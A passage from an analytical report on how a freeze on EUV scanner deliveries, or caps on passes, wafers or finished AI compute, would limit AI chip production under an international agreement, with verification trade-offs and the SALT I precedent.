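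Cleanroom space would probably limit growth first, at particular fabs rather than across the industry. Many upgrades go to older fabs that are already full. If fabs making half of the world's EUV wafers had room to increase output by only 10%, while the others achieved the full 37%, the five-year gain in AI compute would fall from 42% to 28%. Chipmakers could recover part of the difference by moving scanners to newer fabs.

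Packaging seems less likely to limit growth in the central case, because TSMC is already expanding it quickly to match the growth expected if scanner deliveries continue. But a lack of an obscure material can still cause a shortage. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* lists an insulating film, supplied by a company that also makes the seasoning MSG, among the bottlenecks already exposed by the AI build-out.

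The high case, by contrast, requires wafer output to rise by 16% a year and more than double by the end of 2031. The capacity of etching machines, DUV scanners and cleanrooms would also have to more than double, so some of these would probably run short before the EUV fleet reached that output.

Memory and processors are made with the same scanners, and a constant split of passes between them works only if both need to grow at the same rate. In its July interview, ASML forecast that its revenue in 2026 would rise by 75% from memory makers and by about 25% from advanced logic, which suggests that the memory shortage is currently more urgent. If chipmakers had to shift passes from processors to memory, AI compute would grow more slowly than the total number of passes.

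### The case for a higher estimate

The best argument for faster growth is that scanners may be idle far more than the model assumes. Patel estimated on a podcast that scanners process 75 wafers per hour during uptime, while the average scanner in the model could expose 144 per hour at 45 mJ/cm². If his figure describes the real fleet and that dose is right, scanners are busy for only 52% of their available time. Raising that to the central case's 84% would increase output by 61%, compared with the 5% increase the model allows, and the five-year gain in AI compute would be about 120%.

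Scanners are unlikely to sit half idle during a shortage, though, and higher doses would explain part of the gap. At 60 mJ/cm², the same 75 wafers per hour would mean scanners were busy for 63% of their uptime. The fabs' own records would settle the question, and no other missing data would change the estimate as much.

Chipmakers might also cut passes more easily than the central case assumes. Tom's Hardware describes software from ASML's subsidiary Brion that changes the shapes on a mask to get finer patterns from existing Low-NA optics. TSMC already uses such methods heavily. A freeze on scanner upgrades would not necessarily stop this, because the change is in the mask.

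High-NA scanners delivered before the freeze would also add some capacity, but so far they have done very little work compared with Low-NA scanners. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel has exposed more than one million wafers on its High-NA systems. A single busy Low-NA scanner can make about that many passes in a year.

### The case for a lower estimate

Chipmakers may have installed many of the available upgrades by the time a freeze begins. In October, Dassen forecast in *ASML Holding NV* that service and upgrade sales would grow by around 50% in 2026, and said upgrades would largely drive a further rise in the fourth quarter. Each upgrade installed in 2026 raises the starting capacity and leaves less to gain from 2027 onward.

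A bigger risk is that chipmakers would keep moving to finer processes to save electricity and never reduce the dose and number of passes. ASML's executives said on the July call that both DRAM and advanced logic would increasingly shift towards multi-patterning on Low-NA scanners, the opposite of what the central case assumes.

Suppose the average dose rose by a third, to 60 mJ/cm², and the extra passes on newer nodes increased density just enough to keep compute per pass constant. With all other factors at their central values, AI compute would grow by only 5% in five years, or 0.9% a year. If the fleet also lost 3% of its scanners each year because spare parts ran short, AI chip output in 2031 would be about 8% below its starting level.

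A scarcity of scanners would make this outcome less likely. But if electricity remained as scarce as scanner time, making efficient chips could be more profitable, even though their supply would grow more slowly.

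## What a cap could count and which measure would bind

A delivery freeze limits only the number of scanners. An agreement could instead limit something closer to the finished chip, such as exposure passes or wafers. Less capacity growth would then fall outside the limit, but inspectors would need more access to the fabs. Any such limit binds only as long as chipmakers would produce more without it.

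### What published proposals say about scanners

Most proposals for international AI agreements deal with where AI chips are and what their owners do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment, and only those two include caps on chip production. Three include fab inspections.

One of those two is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the draft, any sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the consensus of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block delivery of a new EUV scanner, even to a fab in a member state. The council would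 judge each transfer by the risk that the receiving country would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a production line can keep making them for much longer.

The council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring EUV scanners as a key input, but their article on chip production sets no limit on the number of scanners and does not mention upgrades.

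The other proposal, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), combines production quotas with export controls on chips and tools. Outside the eight, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting access to EUV machines as a way to keep certain actors from making advanced chips. It also suggests inspecting fabs to check that each stays below a maximum number of chips.

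Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could check claims about a fab's output by using its floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a more detailed hypothetical scheme, without recommending it. Countries would declare the location, specifications and unique identifier of each machine that makes advanced AI chips, and instruments on the machines or their power systems would monitor production.

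None of these proposals seems to set a permitted number of scanners or specify whether a limit should count machines, their speed or their exposures. Their main aim is to keep chips and equipment from anyone who is not monitored. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold because there are few suppliers, including the sole maker of EUV scanners. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency agree on limits to computation itself.

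A count of scanners gives only a loose upper bound on output. An NXE:3800E running nonstop at 230 wafers per hour could support about 106,000 wafers a year on a process with 19 EUV passes. At the average rate Patel assumes for real scanners, it would support about 31,000.

### Would freezing deliveries freeze AI compute?

The argument that it would depends on three premises:

1. Advanced AI chips need EUV.
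2. Exposure passes are proportional to the number of scanners.
3. AI compute is proportional to exposure passes.

If all three held, a fixed fleet would produce the same amount of new AI compute each year.

In practice, the best AI chips need EUV. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5 nanometre process, which uses EUV, and chipmakers have since moved their newest accelerators to 3 nanometres. The 7 nanometre route is an exception, but memory would still need EUV, so this route could only about double the AI compute from the same scanners. An entirely new way of making chips could remove the need for EUV, but Barnett thinks this unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

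The link between scanners and passes is much weaker. Passes per scanner more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, and upgrades, lower doses and longer operating hours could raise them further under a freeze.

The compute produced per pass also varies. TSMC's N3E needs fewer passes per wafer than N3B, and newer chip designs get more computing power from the same area of silicon. Chipmakers could also use more of their passes for AI chips and fewer for phone chips.

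Extra exposures would not produce more finished AI accelerators if another input ran short. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that AI chips also depend on advanced packaging, specialised photoresists and unique chemicals. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC dominates the packaging for leading accelerators and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

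The premises therefore support the weaker conclusion that a delivery freeze would remove the largest source of growth in chipmaking capacity but would not hold AI compute constant.

### Six things a cap could count

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds the data | How intrusive checks would be | Commercial secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners delivered | Shipments of new scanners | ASML and customs authorities | Low, with no fab access | How many machines each customer gets |
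| Scanners installed | Serial number, location and status of each machine | Chipmakers and ASML | Moderate, with occasional cleanroom visits | Fab capacity and expansion plans |
| Installed scanners weighted by rated throughput | The same, plus model and upgrades | ASML and chipmakers | Moderate, with configuration checks and speed tests | Upgrade status and source performance |
| Metered exposure passes | Wafers exposed by each scanner | Chipmakers, and partly ASML | High, with a sealed counter on every scanner | Output and idle time, plus doses if inspectors see full logs |
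| Wafer starts | Fresh wafers entering each production line | Chipmakers and suppliers of blank wafers | High, with regular access to production records | Output by process and customer orders |
| Finished AI compute | Number and performance of AI chips completed | Chip designers, packaging companies and test sites | High, with checks at many sites | Sales, yields and unreleased products |

A cap on the number of installed scanners would be looser than a freeze on deliveries if it let owners replace old machines with faster ones. By the earlier fleet estimate, replacing all 85 NXE:3400s with 3800Fs would raise the world's rated throughput by about 14%, and replacing every scanner would raise it by about 44%.

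Weighting each scanner by its rated throughput would close that gap, but ratings at the standard dose understate what a power upgrade adds in a fab that uses higher doses. The measure would also depend on ASML's own ratings, so inspectors would have to check them by timing standard test wafers on a sample of machines.

Much of the data for a pass limit probably exists already. ASML staff published worldwide totals of exposed wafers up to early 2023, so the company had at least aggregate counts from its customers' scanners. Rival countries would want an independent check. Baker suggests monitoring fabs' purchases of materials to detect undeclared production. Photoresist would be a good choice for EUV because every pass uses it. ASML's deliveries of droplet generators, which wear out with use, would give a rough check on running time.

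A wafer counter could protect process secrets by reporting only each fab's monthly total. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study more complex devices that would check how data centres use AI chips without revealing sensitive data. They warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Counting wafers should be easier than interpreting AI workloads, though the counter would still have to resist tampering by the fab that hosts it.

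Choosing the limit would be harder. Under the growth model's starting assumptions, 375 scanners make about 350 million passes a year, but at Patel's rate they make about 220 million. If Patel is right, chipmakers could make almost 60% more passes before a limit of 350 million had any effect. Metering the fleet for a year before setting the limit would establish the true number, although chipmakers might run extra wafers that year to get a higher limit.

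A limit on wafer starts would need separate rules for memory and processors, and probably for each process node. The same accelerator design gives about 30% more computing power per wafer on N2 than on N3E, so a single limit for both would reward a move to N2. If the rules also covered 7-nanometre lines, they would include AI chips made without EUV, which the scanner and pass counts leave out.

Finished compute is the only measure of the six that applies to AI chips alone. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise these chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for matrix calculations. The agreement would still have to define performance, because a chip does more calculations per second with less precise numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "compute quota" but calls it crude and warns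 of several drawbacks.

### Five changes that test each measure

The table shows which measures would register five changes, using these examples:

- **Field upgrade:** a 3600D goes from 160 to 185 wafers per hour.
- **Lower resist dose:** a 3800E's dose falls from 60 to 48 mJ/cm².
- **Fewer EUV passes:** a process goes from 20 passes per wafer to 18.
- **Refurbished scanner:** an owner rebuilds a retired 3400C and returns it to production.
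- **High-NA replacement:** a High-NA scanner at 175 wafers per hour replaces a 3800E at 230, on layers where one High-NA exposure replaces three Low-NA ones.

| Change | Gain in output | Scanners delivered | Scanners installed | Rated throughput | Exposure passes | Wafer starts | Finished AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field upgrade | 16% | Missed | Missed | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
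| Lower resist dose | 16% | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fewer EUV passes | 11% | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| Refurbished scanner | One more machine | Missed, unless the rule covers used machines | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| High-NA replacement | Up to 128% on suitable layers | Counted as one machine | Missed | Falls by 24% | Falls by 24% | Counted | Counted |

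Rated throughput and exposure passes are misleading measures for High-NA scanners, because both fall even though one High-NA scanner does the work of up to 2.3 Low-NA scanners. An agreement could count each High-NA pass as three Low-NA passes, but that would overcount on layers where it replaces only two. The delivery count includes a High-NA scanner only if it arrives after the freeze begins and the rule covers both scanner families.

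Refurbishment is easier to handle, because counting working sets of projection optics would show whether a rebuilt scanner adds to the world total.

Wafer starts can overstate a gain, as they would for TSMC's move from N3B to N3E, which made each chip slightly larger.

The measures also differ in how much growth they would allow. If each limit starts at the fleet's true level and chip designs stay the same, then on the growth estimate's central assumptions AI compute could still rise in five years by 42% under a delivery freeze, 29% under a cap on rated throughput, 12% under a pass limit and 4% under a limit on wafer starts. Only a limit on finished compute would cover gains from better chip design. If those gains added 10% a year, a pass limit would allow AI compute to rise by about 81% over the same period.

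Even a count of finished compute covers only hardware. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The differences between these measures are small by comparison, so an agreement meant to limit AI capabilities would also need rules on training or research.

### Missile launchers and warheads

Arms control offers a close precedent for counting machines instead of what they deliver. The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers, as Scher and colleagues note. A launcher is a silo in the ground or a tube on a submarine. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

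Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles, and each warhead could hit a separate target. An American silo that had held a single-warhead missile could hold a Minuteman III with three warheads and still count as one launcher. Negotiators could have foreseen this, because the United States had begun deploying the Minuteman III in 1970.

Counting launchers still made sense at the time, because satellites could detect silos but not the number of warheads inside a missile's nose cone. According to Baker, the two countries verified some of their treaties using only satellites and, presumably, spies.

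Later treaties limited warheads too, but required much more access. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and Scher and colleagues report that inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years. Wasil and colleagues report that under New START, between the United States and Russia, inspectors could check the number of warheads on deployed missiles during 18 visits a year.

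A scanner resembles a launcher, and the AI compute it produces resembles the warheads. As in 1972, the means of getting more from each machine are already available. But a Minuteman III tripled the warheads in a silo at once, while an upgrade typically makes a scanner 5 to 20% faster. A cap on scanners would therefore lose its effect more slowly than SALT I's cap on launchers, at least until gains in chip design accumulated. One company also makes and services every EUV scanner, which would give an EUV agreement an advantage that SALT I lacked.

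### The case for a simple count

A delivery freeze would be far easier to verify than any other measure. ASML is the only seller of EUV scanners and has few customers for them, and each machine takes months to assemble at the buyer's site. Inspectors could compare ASML's records with customs data and visit its factories without entering a fab. A violation would also be unambiguous, whereas two countries could dispute a pass count for months.

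It would also limit how quickly a country could expand production if it left the agreement. Under a pass limit alone, chipmakers could keep buying scanners and leave them partly idle, and a country that withdrew could immediately run them at full speed. Scher and colleagues propose their limit on AI chip production for a similar reason, to stop countries from building excess capacity that they could use after withdrawing.

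The main objection to a cap on deliveries is that a shortage of scanners would push chipmakers towards the changes that a delivery count misses. A limit on EUV passes would remove much of the benefit of faster scanners, but it would give chipmakers a stronger reason to use fewer passes per wafer or return to DUV.

Both kinds of limit would also affect phones, cars and every other product that uses EUV chips. AI companies could outbid those buyers, so AI compute could grow even if total passes did not. A limit on finished AI compute avoids this problem.

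Companies would probably resist any of these measures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that chip producers already have considerable power over prices, so further limits on supply would probably reduce their profits rather than raise them. Chipmakers would then have a motive both to lobby against a cap and to look for growth that it did not count.

The delivery count seems the better choice for a country that wants to slow AI chip production without opening its fabs to rivals. It allows more growth than a pass limit, but the data it needs are much easier to obtain and harder to falsify. Neither measure would be enough for an agreement meant to hold AI compute nearly constant.

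### Combining limits

An agreement could freeze deliveries and require a licence for each field upgrade. ASML would be the natural point of control, because it supplies the hardware and the software that unlocks higher speeds. Repairs that restored a scanner's original rating would need no licence.

Regulators could also license upgrades to offset the loss of old machines. The estimated fleet has a total rated throughput of about 67,700 wafers per hour. If it lost 0.5% of that a year, regulators could keep the total level by approving about 13 upgrades a year, each raising a 3600D from 160 to 185 wafers per hour. Chipmakers could still increase output through lower doses, longer hours and fewer passes, none of which would need a licence.

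Another option is to adjust a pass limit each year for productivity:

**New pass limit = old pass limit × (1 + permitted growth in compute) ÷ (1 + growth in compute per pass)**

If compute per pass rose by 10% a year and the agreement permitted no growth in AI compute, the limit on passes would fall by 9% in the first year and 38% over five years. Chipmakers would have to leave more and more of their scanners' capacity unused, which would make the agreement harder to sustain each year. Permitting 5% growth would reduce the yearly cut to about 4.5%.

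An expert panel could adjust the pass limit through regular reviews, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for limits on AI training. But the panel would need figures for both passes and finished AI compute, and with those figures the agreement could limit finished compute directly. Pass counts would still help expose cheating, since a fab that made many more exposures than its declared chips required would have to explain the difference.

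A delivery freeze combined with a yearly limit on finished AI compute would not require meters inside the fabs. The freeze would limit the capacity a country would have if it withdrew, and the compute limit would count gains from upgrades, resists and chip design. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already contains most of the necessary powers, though the council would have to use its control of equipment to limit total capacity as well as diversion. The weak point would be tracking every AI chip, including those from 7 nanometre fabs.

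An agreement could also begin with the simplest measure and add others later. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A delivery freeze with a register of installed scanners could start quickly. In the first few years, while the freeze still held back most of the planned growth, negotiators could test pass counters and agree on how to measure finished compute.
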